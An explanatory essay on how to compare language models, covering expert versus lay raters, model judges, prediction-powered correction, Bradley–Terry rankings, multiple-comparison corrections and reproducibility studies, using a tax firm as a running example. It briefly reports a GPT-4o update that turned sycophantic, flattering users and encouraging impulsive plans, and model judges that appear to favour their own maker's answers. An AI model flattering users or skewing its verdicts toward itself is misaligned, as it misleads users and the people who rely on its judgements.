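The stable averages may also hide changes for particular systems. The GemTrans system scored about 5 points higher than the IRB-MT system when passages were shown alone, but 2.3 points lower when they were shown within their documents. Kim and colleagues describe the overall rankings as nearly identical across settings. This reversal could be due to chance, because the study used only 23 documents and two of them supplied almost half of the judgements. But if it is real, a firm that compared these two systems on isolated passages would choose the wrong one.

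The study covered one language pair and one scoring method. Its mixed documents were inconsistent only in ways such as vocabulary and formality, while sentence order and content stayed intact. Raters might have lowered their scores for a document that contradicted itself. Still, the tax firm would be wise to give the adviser the client's file and ask a specific question, such as "Does this reply fit with what we have already told the client?"

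### Patterns across many outputs

Some faults appear only across many outputs. An opening such as "Thank you for reaching out about this" is harmless in one letter but becomes tiresome when a model uses it in fifty. A rater who sees one output from each model can't detect the repetition, even with unlimited time and expertise.

Roongta and colleagues measured this by giving 18 models 112 writing tasks, such as emails and short essays, and collecting up to ten outputs from each model for each task. For every task, they found the most common first five words and calculated the share of the model's outputs that began with them. If *p* is the average share and *N* the number of outputs per task, the score is

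100 × (*p* − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)

so a model that never repeats an opening scores 0 and one that always uses the same opening scores 100. Mistral Large scored 91.2, which means that on average about 92% of its outputs for a task began with the same five words. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 24.8, or about 32% of outputs. Correct email greetings explain little of this gap, since Mistral Large still scored 90.0 after the researchers removed greetings and headings.

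The project also has a public website where visitors see one output from each of two unnamed models and pick the "sloppier" one. The models' ratings there barely correlated with their overall scores for repetitive writing (−0.07), but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 0.41. There were too few votes to show whether visitors' judgements follow the measured faults.

Whether repetition matters depends on who reads the outputs. A tax firm's client who gets one letter a year won't notice a standard opening, and the firm may even want one. An employer who reads 50 cover letters from the same model will notice the repetition, and that will hurt the applicants.

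A consistent slant can be more serious. Suppose model B recommends the interpretation that saves the client money whenever the tax rules are unclear. An adviser who sees these recommendations one at a time may approve them all, because each is defensible. But if the arguments on both sides were usually about equally strong, a model without a slant would recommend the cheaper interpretation about half the time, and the chance of ten recommendations all going the same way would be 1 in 512. The firm could end up with hundreds of clients exposed to the same challenge from the tax authority.

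To detect such patterns, a study can show raters a set of outputs from each model instead of one. The adviser might read ten letters by A and ten by B, then say which set the firm should send out. Ten prompts then give only one judgement, so the firm would get only 20 comparisons from 200 prompts, no more than in its first study.

When someone can define the pattern precisely, counting it takes less work than a rater study. Software can compare the openings of thousands of letters, and one adviser can classify the unclear cases. To find patterns that nobody has defined yet, the firm could have an expert read many outputs from each model in a row before it decides what to count.

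## Do experts find differences that other evaluation methods miss?

Instead of asking its advisers to compare A and B, the tax firm could pay online workers, use a model judge, run an automatic test, or let staff use both models for a month and count the complaints. Experts have sometimes found a difference that one of these methods missed. But in many of those cases the experts also saw harder prompts or more context, which may explain part of what they found.

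### Lay raters and the translation dispute

The best-documented comparisons of experts and lay raters come from machine translation, mostly from before modern chatbots. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) reported that Microsoft's system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Bilingual online workers had scored single sentences from 0 to 100 without seeing the rest of the article. The paper defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations, so a small or careless study could show parity more easily than a good one.

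Läubli, Sennrich and Volk re-tested the claim on the same translations in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). They hired professional translators with almost 14 years' experience on average and showed them a human translation beside Microsoft's. Some also saw the Chinese text and judged accuracy, while others saw only the English and judged fluency. Both groups judged single sentences and whole articles.

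| Criterion | Text shown | Non-tied judgements | Preference rate for the human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sentence | 189 | 46% |
| Accuracy | Article | 178 | 58% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 172 | 62% |
| Fluency | Article | 143 | 69% |

Only the first rate, for the accuracy of single sentences, did not differ significantly from 50%, so on that measure the professionals found no more of a gap than the online workers had. Some errors were easier to notice in whole articles. In one article, Microsoft's system gave the same app three different names, each of which could seem correct in a single sentence.

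The 58% is weaker evidence than it looks, because four translators judged the same 50 articles and the significance test treated their judgements as independent. If judgements of the same article have a correlation of 0.2, which is within the range of the raters' kappas (0.13 to 0.32), the p-value rises from about 0.03 to about 0.08. The fluency result for articles would still be significant.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) compared expert raters with non-experts. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers, the non-experts, ranked a human translation and machine translations from Microsoft and Google, with the neighbouring sentences in view. On text first written in Chinese, the professionals ranked the human translation significantly above Microsoft's. The researchers also ranked it first, but the difference from Microsoft's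 was not significant. The professionals agreed with each other more (kappa 0.25) than the researchers did (0.13).

Five raters are too few to separate the effect of expertise from other differences between them. For example, all three researchers were native Chinese speakers, while one of the professionals was a native English speaker. Also, a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the groups differ.

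Toral and colleagues found another reason for the original result. Half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, which made them easier to translate back. On those sentences, the five raters put Microsoft's system slightly ahead of the human translation. When the team reanalysed the online workers' original scores using only sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations scored significantly higher. The online workers had detected the gap, but the easier sentences hid it in the average.

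A larger study gives stronger evidence that expertise matters. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark every error in human and machine translations from a 2020 competition, with the whole document in view. The penalty was 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones. Separate groups of lay raters and professionals scored the same translations from 0 to 6. The table gives some of the English-to-German results.

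| Translation | Competition rank, out of 10 | Lay score | Professional score | Error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 1 | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 3 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Worst machine translation | 8 | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

On the same scale and the same texts, the professionals' average scores spanned 1.84 points and the lay raters' only 0.46. One text the lay raters misjudged was a paraphrase, which linguists had made by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could, so it was correct but not literal. Lay raters scored it below the best machine translation, while professionals scored it above every machine translation.

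The competition's own raters, who were researchers and translators for this language pair, had ranked the paraphrase last, so a job title doesn't guarantee a careful rating. For Chinese to English, the competition used online workers, who ranked one human translation last of nine, while Freitag and colleagues' professionals ranked it second of ten. But the online workers also had less information, because they compared each output with another English translation instead of the Chinese original.

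The professionals' simple scores mostly ranked the systems in the same order as their detailed error marks, which suggests that the choice of rater mattered more than the method. Almost all the automatic measures that Freitag and colleagues tested also agreed better with the error marks than the competition's human ratings did. This comparison assumes the professionals' marks are correct, but it suggests that hasty human ratings can be less accurate than automatic measures.

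Professionals also need the right question. In the 2026 English-to-Korean study, those who scored passages one at a time didn't mark down inconsistent documents.

### Model judges

A model judge can compare thousands of outputs in the time an expert needs for a few, but it may share some of the weaknesses of lay raters. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human raters on 20 datasets. Where people had rated on a scale, every model's scores correlated better with those of non-experts than with those of experts. The researchers suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, but they call this speculative. The experts and non-experts had also largely rated different datasets, so the experts' tasks may have been harder to judge. On one set of chatbot conversations that both groups had labelled for safety,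 GPT-4o agreed about equally poorly with experts (kappa −0.20) and online workers (−0.22). Current models may do better than those tested.

GDPval's automatic grader, based on GPT-5, makes the same comparisons as the human graders. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The gap looks small partly because both figures include agreement by chance. If experts independently pick the better output 82% of the time, as assumed earlier, the grader would have to pick it about 74% of the time to agree with them 65.7% of the time.

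The grader also could not assess some work because it had no internet access, could run only Python code, and processed sounds other than speech poorly. The team excluded 12 of the 220 tasks for such reasons. A human video editor would hear a badly timed sound effect that the grader might miss.

The grader agreed less with experts about work from OpenAI's stronger models. Some of this is expected, because experts also agreed less with each other about strong models. But the grader came closest to matching the experts' agreement with each other when it judged models from other companies. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. Lower agreement doesn't prove favouritism, since a grader that was too harsh on OpenAI's models would also disagree with experts.

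The direction of the mistakes matters more than their number. Suppose A and B are equally good, each giving the better answer on half of the prompts. Every adviser picks the better answer 80% of the time, and their mistakes favour A and B equally often. A model judge is also right 80% of the time, but all its mistakes favour B. The judge then agrees with each adviser on 68% of pairs, as often as two advisers agree with each other. Yet the advisers pick A on 50% of pairs and the judge picks it on only 30%.

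### Can a model replace a human rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal way to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets aside each person in turn and tests whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person does. This is a non-inferiority test, and its margin lets the model do slightly worse than the person because the model's labels are much cheaper.

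On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt, but a model chosen in advance might not usually pass. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) applied a related test to 18 models on 20 datasets. The test replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the group falls too far. It works even when different people label different items, as they often do in large studies. Models passed in 35% of the combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best of several prompts for each. Choosing the best prompt afterward also gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

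If three experts are guessing, a model that guesses will agree with them as well as they agree with each other. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend their test only when agreement between people, measured by alpha, is at least 0.2. Even when agreement is higher, the imagined judge whose mistakes all favour B could pass the original test, because it matches the advisers as often as they match each other. The tax firm would also need to compare how often the judge and the advisers prefer B on the same pairs.

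### A few expert labels and many model judgements

A study can use a model judge for most of its prompts and experts to correct the judge's errors. In the simplest version of this method, called prediction-powered inference, the estimate is

judge's average on all prompts + (experts' average − judge's average on the prompts that both rated)

Suppose a judge prefers A on 60% of 1,000 pairs. The adviser rates a random 100 of those pairs and prefers A on 52, while the judge prefers A on 58 of the same 100. The judge's rate is 6 percentage points higher than the adviser's on those 100 pairs, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 54%.

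The correction is uncertain. If the adviser and the judge disagreed on 20 of the 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 63%. The adviser's 100 judgements alone would give 42% to 62%, so the judge's 1,000 judgements would add little precision. If they disagreed on only 6 pairs, the interval would shrink to about 48% to 60%. More elaborate versions of the correction give the judge less weight when it is less accurate, but they still depend on how closely the judge agrees with the experts.

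Dorm and Vesterbacka used this method to evaluate their company's search tool. They compared answers from Claude Opus 5 with and without the tool, so the study tested the tool rather than comparing two models. The model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, measured the share of required claims that each answer stated. By this measure, the tool raised the share by 10.0 percentage points over all 179 questions, with a 95% interval of 5.8 to 14.2.

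Three experts labelled a sample of the same answers without knowing which were produced with the tool. They found a gain of 24.9 points on 22 randomly drawn questions. The judge found a gain of 29.9 points on those 22, three times its overall figure, so the sample happened to include many questions on which the tool helped. The researchers then added 18 more questions and weighted the sample to correct for this, which gave a combined estimate of 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0.

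The combined interval is four times as wide as the judge's and includes zero. The judge's interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions but is calculated as if the judge's verdicts were correct. The combined interval also accounts for the judge's errors, and the experts labelled too few answers to measure those well. The judge found no difference on 88 of the 179 questions, and the experts' sample included only two of these. With simple weighting, if the experts found a 25-point gain on just one of those two, the overall estimate would rise by about 6 points.

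The experts' labels support the judge's assessment that the tool helped, but they can't support a precise estimate of how much. A better sample would have included more questions on which the judge found no gap, because those are the most useful for finding differences that only experts can see.

### Automatic tests

Benchmarks often suggest that compressing a model to make it cheaper to run changes little. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) compared Cohere's Command R+ with several compressed versions. Native-level speakers, who were not subject experts, and a GPT-4 judge compared answers to the same 150 difficult prompts in each language. The table shows results for a version that stored most of its numbers in 4 bits instead of 16.

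| Language | Average change in benchmark scores | Net win rate, people | Net win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.3% | −16.6% | −10.5% |
| Spanish | −0.5% | −4.6% | −16.6% |
| Japanese | −1.7% | −16.0% | −15.3% |
| Korean | −0.6% | −4.6% | −5.8% |

Marchisio and colleagues describe the Japanese result as a drop of 16.0% in human evaluation compared with 1.7% on automatic tests, and conclude that automatic tests severely underestimate the damage. But the two percentages measure different things. A net win rate of −16% means the compressed version won about 42% of comparisons and lost 58%, not that its answers were 16% worse. If compression made every answer slightly clumsier without changing any facts, a test of facts would show no loss, while careful readers might prefer the original every time.

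The Japanese figure is also uncertain. With 150 independent comparisons, its 95% interval is about −32% to 0. It was one of 30 results from human raters, who in Japanese preferred a less compressed version to the original by 7.4%. The four-language average of −10.5% is better evidence of a real loss. Its p-value would be about 0.01 if all 600 comparisons were independent, but the four languages shared the same prompts.

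Prompt difficulty probably explains part of the gap. On an easier set, the average net win rate was only −4.1%, and Japanese raters slightly preferred the compressed version. Automatic tests could also show large losses on hard enough questions. In a smaller model, the same kind of compression cut maths scores by an average of 13.1% across languages other than English.

GPT-4's ratings showed an average loss of 12.1%, similar to the human raters' result, though the two differed on French and Spanish. In this study, side-by-side comparisons on realistic prompts, by either people or a model, revealed a loss that the benchmarks had largely missed.

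Automatic tests have found other gaps that people missed, such as the weak factual knowledge of the models that imitated ChatGPT's style. The tax firm could use software to check every calculation and deadline, and have its advisers judge what the software can't, such as whether a client would understand the advice.

### Use by the public

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the results of automatic tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days.

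The testers were experienced model designers who spent a long time talking to each new version. They knew they were testing an update, so the comparison was not blinded. They noticed that something was wrong but did not identify the main fault, sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. Some were more concerned about a change in tone.

The users' approval was weak evidence that the update was safe to release. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company believes probably made the model more agreeable. Testing whether users liked the model could therefore reward that agreeableness. A blinded expert comparison might have missed the problem too, because a warm, encouraging answer can look better than a blunt one when a rater reads a single pair.

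OpenAI now says it will block a release because of such concerns even when other measures look good. This one case doesn't show how much weight the concerns deserve, since OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. The tax firm could check for the fault more directly by sending each model the same question twice, once from a client who is sure an expense is deductible and once from a client who is sure it isn't. An adviser could then see whether the model changed its answer to please the client.

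Users of Anthropic's Claude noticed a different kind of fault in August and September 2025. Three separate technical failures had made its answers worse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic's systems sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and selected lower-quality responses too often. On September 12, Anthropic reported in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found the causes and put fixes in place.

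In *Anthropic*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a test that checks only the final result can miss them. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems had occurred.

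Experts could easily have missed these faults too, since a small set of outputs may not include a fault that affects only some requests. A study also tests only the system that produced its outputs. If the tax firm collects its outputs in one afternoon through a developer account, it learns little about a fault that appears the following week in the app its staff use. The firm could reduce this risk by collecting outputs through that app on several days, and by repeating a small comparison once the models are in use.

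User reports are hard to interpret because they involve no blinding or controlled comparison. People complain about models that haven't changed, and satisfied users mostly say nothing. When users reported problems with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in March 2026, the company at first struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic says that neither its staff's use of the tool nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. It eventually traced them to several changes that had affected different groups of users at different times. One was an instruction to write less, which, combined with other changes, had made the code worse.

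Complaints are still a good source of prompts. If the tax firm's staff say that B has become careless about deadlines, the firm can collect client questions that involve deadlines, generate new outputs from both models, and have an adviser compare them blind.

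## How are several models ranked, and does the ranking hold for other prompts and raters?

If the tax firm is choosing among five models instead of two, it can compare every pair, but it then needs to combine the ten preference rates into one ranking. It also needs to know whether other advisers, reading answers to next year's emails, would rank the models in the same order.

### The Bradley–Terry model

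The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single number, its strength *s*. The probability that raters prefer model *i* to model *j* is then

*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

Suppose advisers prefer A to B two times in three, and B to C just as often. A is then twice as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, so their strengths could be 4, 2 and 1. The formula predicts that advisers will prefer A to C with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, even if nobody has compared the two.

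Real votes never fit this pattern exactly, so software looks for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. These are the strengths that maximise

Σ *w*ᵢⱼ log[*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)]

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of times raters preferred *i* to *j*, and the sum runs over every pair in both directions. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side. With the best-fitting strengths, the predicted number of wins for each model equals its actual number.

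Leaderboards often convert strengths into Elo points, a scale from chess on which a model that is ten times as strong scores 400 points more. In the example, A leads B by 120 points and C by 241. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, describe the traditional way to calculate Elo ratings, which updates them after every comparison:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

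If *K* is 32, a win over an equally rated model adds 16 points. The final ratings depend partly on the order of the comparisons unless software fits all the votes at once.

The fit breaks down if one model wins every comparison, because a higher strength always fits slightly better and the estimate grows without limit. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) avoids this by adding half a win to each model in every pair. In their study of AI-written research proposals, Wang and colleagues decided in advance that if the fit broke down this way, they would interpret only the order of the models, not the size of the gaps.

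### When preferences run in a circle

A single strength per model can't describe every set of preferences. Suppose a third of the advisers rank the models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the advisers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The group's preferences form a cycle even though each adviser's ranking is consistent.

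With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three models the same strength and predicts a 50% preference rate for each pair. It would give the same result for three models that the advisers couldn't tell apart. A knockout contest would be worse, because it would produce a clear winner that depended on the order of the comparisons. The firm would choose C if it compared A with B first and then the winner with C, but it would choose A if it started with B and C.

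The firm can detect a circle by comparing each pair directly and checking the observed preference rates against the predicted ones. If it had skipped the comparison of A with C, it would have had only the predicted 80% and missed that just a third of advisers prefer A to C.

Wang and colleagues checked four models and found no circle, since each model beat every model ranked below it. Their figures also fit the formula well. Among comparisons with a clear winner, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 90 of 128, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GLM-5 in 143 of 161. From these two results, the formula predicts that GPT-5.2 would beat GLM-5 95% of the time, and it won 154 of 161, or 96%. However, a single model judged all the comparisons, and a circle that comes from different tastes within a group of people is less likely to appear with only one judge.

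### Ten comparisons at once

Five models make ten pairs, so the firm has the same problem as a team that tests ten criteria. If the models were all equally good and the tests independent, the firm would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one false difference. The 24 systems that Chen and colleagues ranked in Ideation Arena make 276 pairs, so about 14 pairs would appear to differ even if all the systems were equally good.

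The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten pairs would need a p-value of 0.005 or less. Holm's correction gives the same protection but detects more real differences. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9, and so on. The researcher stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that pair and the remaining pairs as not significant. The chance of finding even one false difference stays at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

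Suppose six of the firm's ten pairs have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009, 0.03 and 0.04, and the other four are above 0.05.

| p-value | Holm's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05/10 = 0.0050 | Significant |
| 0.004 | 0.05/9 = 0.0056 | Significant |
| 0.006 | 0.05/8 = 0.0063 | Significant |
| 0.009 | 0.05/7 = 0.0071 | Not significant, so stop |

Without a correction, the firm would report six differences. Holm's method leaves three and Bonferroni's leaves two.

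The stricter threshold requires more judgements. With 80% power and no ties, detecting a true preference rate of 60% takes 194 judgements at a threshold of 0.05 but about 330 at 0.005. The firm can use a less strict threshold if it makes fewer comparisons. If it already uses model A and only wants to know whether any of the other four is better, it needs four comparisons instead of ten.

### A stable ranking from noisy votes

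Ideation Arena shows how a large study can produce a stable ranking even though two raters agree on a single comparison only slightly more often than chance. It ranked 14 models working alone and five research agents, each in two versions built on different models, for a total of 24 systems. A research agent is software that takes a model through several steps, such as drafting and criticising an idea. In total, 105 computer science researchers cast more than 6,000 votes, or about 23 for each pair of systems. That is too few to separate most pairs directly, but each system took part in more than 500 comparisons on average, and all of those comparisons help to estimate its strength.

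Chen and colleagues tested the ranking by dropping a random half of the raters and ranking the systems again. Across 200 such trials, the average rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. When they left out one research area at a time, the average was 0.998.

A correlation of 0.98 still leaves room for changes. The rank correlation is

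1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *d* is the number of places each system moves and *n* is the number of systems. With 24 systems, 0.98 corresponds to a typical move of about 1.4 places. The ranking therefore says little about close neighbours. Claude 4.5 Opus came third with 1,221.2 points and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fourth with 1,220.7, a gap that predicts a preference rate of 50.1%. The wide range of systems also helped to keep the correlation high. The top system led the bottom one by 619 points, which predicts that researchers would prefer it 97% of the time.

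The test also overstates how well the ranking holds across raters, because the remaining half of the raters had contributed to the full ranking. If the two halves' errors are independent, a correlation of 0.98 between one half and the whole implies a correlation of roughly 0.92 between the halves. A ranking from a new panel of 105 similar researchers would correlate with the original at about 0.96, which is still high.

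Dropping raters can't reveal a bias they all share, such as a preference for long proposals. Chen and colleagues adjusted for length by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model for how much longer one proposal was than the other. The adjusted ranking for overall quality had a correlation of only 0.84 with the original, equivalent to a typical move of four places. The adjustment may also have removed some real quality, since longer proposals can be better, but the result shows that a ranking can be very stable across raters and still change much more when quality is defined differently.

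### Other prompts

A ranking describes performance on the prompts in the study, and researchers sometimes choose prompts that bring out differences between the models. Boubdir and colleagues did this with six small models from 2022 and 2023. For each prompt, they measured how different two models' answers were, using the probabilities each model had given to the words in its own answer, and sorted the pairs from most to least different. Raters declared up to 54% fewer ties among the top 20% of pairs than in a random selection.

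Fewer ties mean fewer wasted judgements, but the preference rate now describes unusual prompts. Suppose A's and B's answers differ sharply on a fifth of the tax firm's emails, mostly those about disputed expenses. Advisers prefer A on 70% of these emails and on 45% of the rest. Across the whole inbox the models are equal, since

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 45% = 50%

but a study of the most different pairs would report a preference rate of 70% for A.

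If the firm ranks several models this way, each pair may face a different test, because the prompts that best separate A from B may not be those that best separate B from C. A model's strength would then have no single meaning. The firm could instead use one set of prompts for all the models, with extra emails about disputed expenses, and weight the results by how common each kind of email is.

Selecting pairs after the raters have judged them has a similar effect. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a test of how well automatic judges predict people's preferences in creative writing, kept a pair only if at least two of three raters preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. That makes sense for testing a judge against clear answers, but if the tax firm discarded every pair its advisers disagreed on, it would lose the evidence that two models are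 close.

Most rankings also use only one output per model for each prompt. With enough prompts, this gives a fair estimate of average performance, but it can't show whether a model that won on a particular prompt would win on it again. One unusually good output can also affect several comparisons. Wang and colleagues collected one proposal from each of four models on each of 200 topics, so each proposal appeared in three comparisons. When they allowed for this by resampling whole topics, the confidence intervals for the models' strengths became 11% to 27% wider, but the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

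### Other versions and settings

The same model can rank very differently depending on the software around it. Ideation Arena included DeepSeek V3.2 on its own and inside five research agents.

| How DeepSeek V3.2 was used | Rank out of 24 | Elo points | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| In AI-Researcher | 2 | 1,277 | 99,068 |
| On its own | 7 | 1,100 | 14,860 |
| In Virtual Scientists | 15 | 930 | 48,532 |
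| In ResearchAgent | 17 | 911 | 119,009 |
| In SciMON | 18 | 872 | 32,595 |
| In MOOSE-Chem | 22 | 821 | 104,535 |

Given the 177-point gap between the first two rows, researchers would be expected to prefer the AI-Researcher version to the plain model about 73% of the time. Extra computation doesn't explain the differences between agents, because ResearchAgent and MOOSE-Chem used even more tokens than AI-Researcher and ranked far lower. The agents' ranks may not apply to the original products, because Chen and colleagues removed the agents' search tools and outside databases so that every system worked from the same information. This may have hurt some agents more than others.

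Rankings also go out of date. Chen and colleagues describe theirs as a snapshot, and it places GPT-5.1 first but includes no GPT-6 model. When the team reran a test of 14 model judges, they could not repeat it exactly because the original versions of three were no longer available. A firm that relies on a ranking should record the exact version and settings of each model, and repeat at least some comparisons when either changes.

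### Other raters

Collecting more judgements from the same kind of rater won't show what a different group would prefer. If the tax firm's advisers all trained at an office that values short letters, thousands of their judgements could produce a ranking that advisers elsewhere would reject. Ideation Arena's panel was also narrow in one respect, as 81 of its 105 researchers listed language models among their interests.

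Chen and colleagues ran small trials with four biologists and four physicists. Both groups ranked the four systems they compared in the same order as the computer scientists had. This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because the four systems had ranked 1st, 2nd, 7th and 21st in the main study. In biology, the confidence intervals for the top two overlapped widely.

Testing whether culture affects a ranking requires people from different cultures to judge the same outputs. *Beyond Correctness* recruited four raters for English texts and seven for Chinese ones, but the two groups scored different texts. Any difference in their preferences could therefore come from the texts, the languages or the raters.

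Han and Kim show how much the choice of rater can affect a ranking, although their new raters were models. They took 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public had voted on answers from nine systems, and had five models judge the same pairs. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ranked only 2 in the opposite order from the public. Two larger Claude models each reversed 6, and GPT-6 Luna reversed 15.

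All five judges often disagreed with the public about single answers. Even the closest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a kappa of only 0.30. Its disagreements largely averaged out across many answers, but GPT-6 Luna's did not, partly because it favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the public did. More verdicts wouldn't necessarily have helped, since up to 100 from GPT-6 Luna failed to reliably reproduce the public's preference in 16 of the 23 pairs of systems where that preference was reasonably clear. This shows that a ranking can depend on who or what does the judging, but it doesn't prove that GPT-6 Luna judged the answers badly, because the public can also be wrong.

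### When researchers repeated human evaluations

ReproHum, a UK-funded project, set out to test whether human evaluations of language systems give the same results when other laboratories repeat them. To find studies to repeat, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, identified 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and judged 116 suitable. Fewer than 5% of those gave enough public information for a repeat. The team wrote to each paper's authors, received replies for 39% of the papers, and eventually obtained full details for experiments from 15 papers, or 13%. Five of the six experiments it first chose to repeat had flaws or errors.

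The project then changed its plan, corrected experiments where necessary, and asked two laboratories to repeat each one. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report 14 repeats by the project's partner laboratories. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight more. Each repeat covered one quality, such as fluency, and the reports give the number of system pairs that kept their original order. The 22 repeats confirmed the order of 116 of 154 pairs (75%), while guessing would confirm about half. Eleven repeats confirmed every order.

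Some of the reversals matter little because the original scores were almost equal. In one experiment on fluency, raters preferred a system called DExperts to GPT-2 on 30% of pairs, preferred GPT-2 on 30%, and called 40% ties. In the repeats, they preferred DExperts by 39% to 38% and by 35% to 33%. The 2024 report counts this as a changed result because the most common verdict went from a tie to a win for DExperts, but the net win rate was at most 2%.

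Other reversals are harder to dismiss. In an experiment on whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning, one paraphrasing system came first of six with about 90 points out of 100, but came last with 46 when the experiment was repeated. In another experiment, three raters ranked a human-written explanation of a fact check and two automatic ones by how well they covered the important points, and the human explanation came first. Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated this experiment with three new raters in *ReproHum #0087-01* and got the same order. At a second laboratory, three raters put the human explanation last. If only one laboratory had repeated the experiment, the original ranking would have seemed either clearly confirmed or clearly contradicted, depending on the laboratory.

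Scores can also change greatly while the ranking stays mostly the same. In one study, researchers counted the repetitions in six systems' texts and found none for three of the systems. A different laboratory found between 9 and 13 for each of those three, but confirmed the order of 11 of the 15 pairs of systems. Scores therefore call for more caution when they are used to check an absolute standard, such as "no more than one repetition in 100 texts", than when they are used only to decide which system is better.

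The experiments with the most repeatable results tended to ask simple questions that compared outputs directly. In one, people chose which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original text. On a scale from −100 to 100, the top system scored 58 in the first experiment and 57 in both repeats, and all six orders held each time. Belz and colleagues also found that experiments with more raters usually gave more similar scores. These patterns come from few experiments, which differed in several ways at once, so they don't show how much each feature helped.

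The rating method may matter less for systems' overall ranks. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compared three ways of ranking translation systems. Raters marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or only chose the better of two. All three methods gave the same ranking for Chinese to English. For English to German, choosing the better translation reversed the order of one pair of systems, but the difference was not significant.

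The ReproHum repeats are limited evidence about expert comparisons because the project left out studies that needed highly specialised raters, such as doctors, and those that would have cost more than about $2,000 in rater payments. The laboratories also showed new raters the original systems' outputs, so the repeats tested whether other people would judge the same texts in the same way. A ranking that was reproduced could still change with new prompts or outputs. The tax firm could test new prompts, outputs and raters together by drawing a fresh sample of emails, generating new answers, and sending them to advisers at another office.
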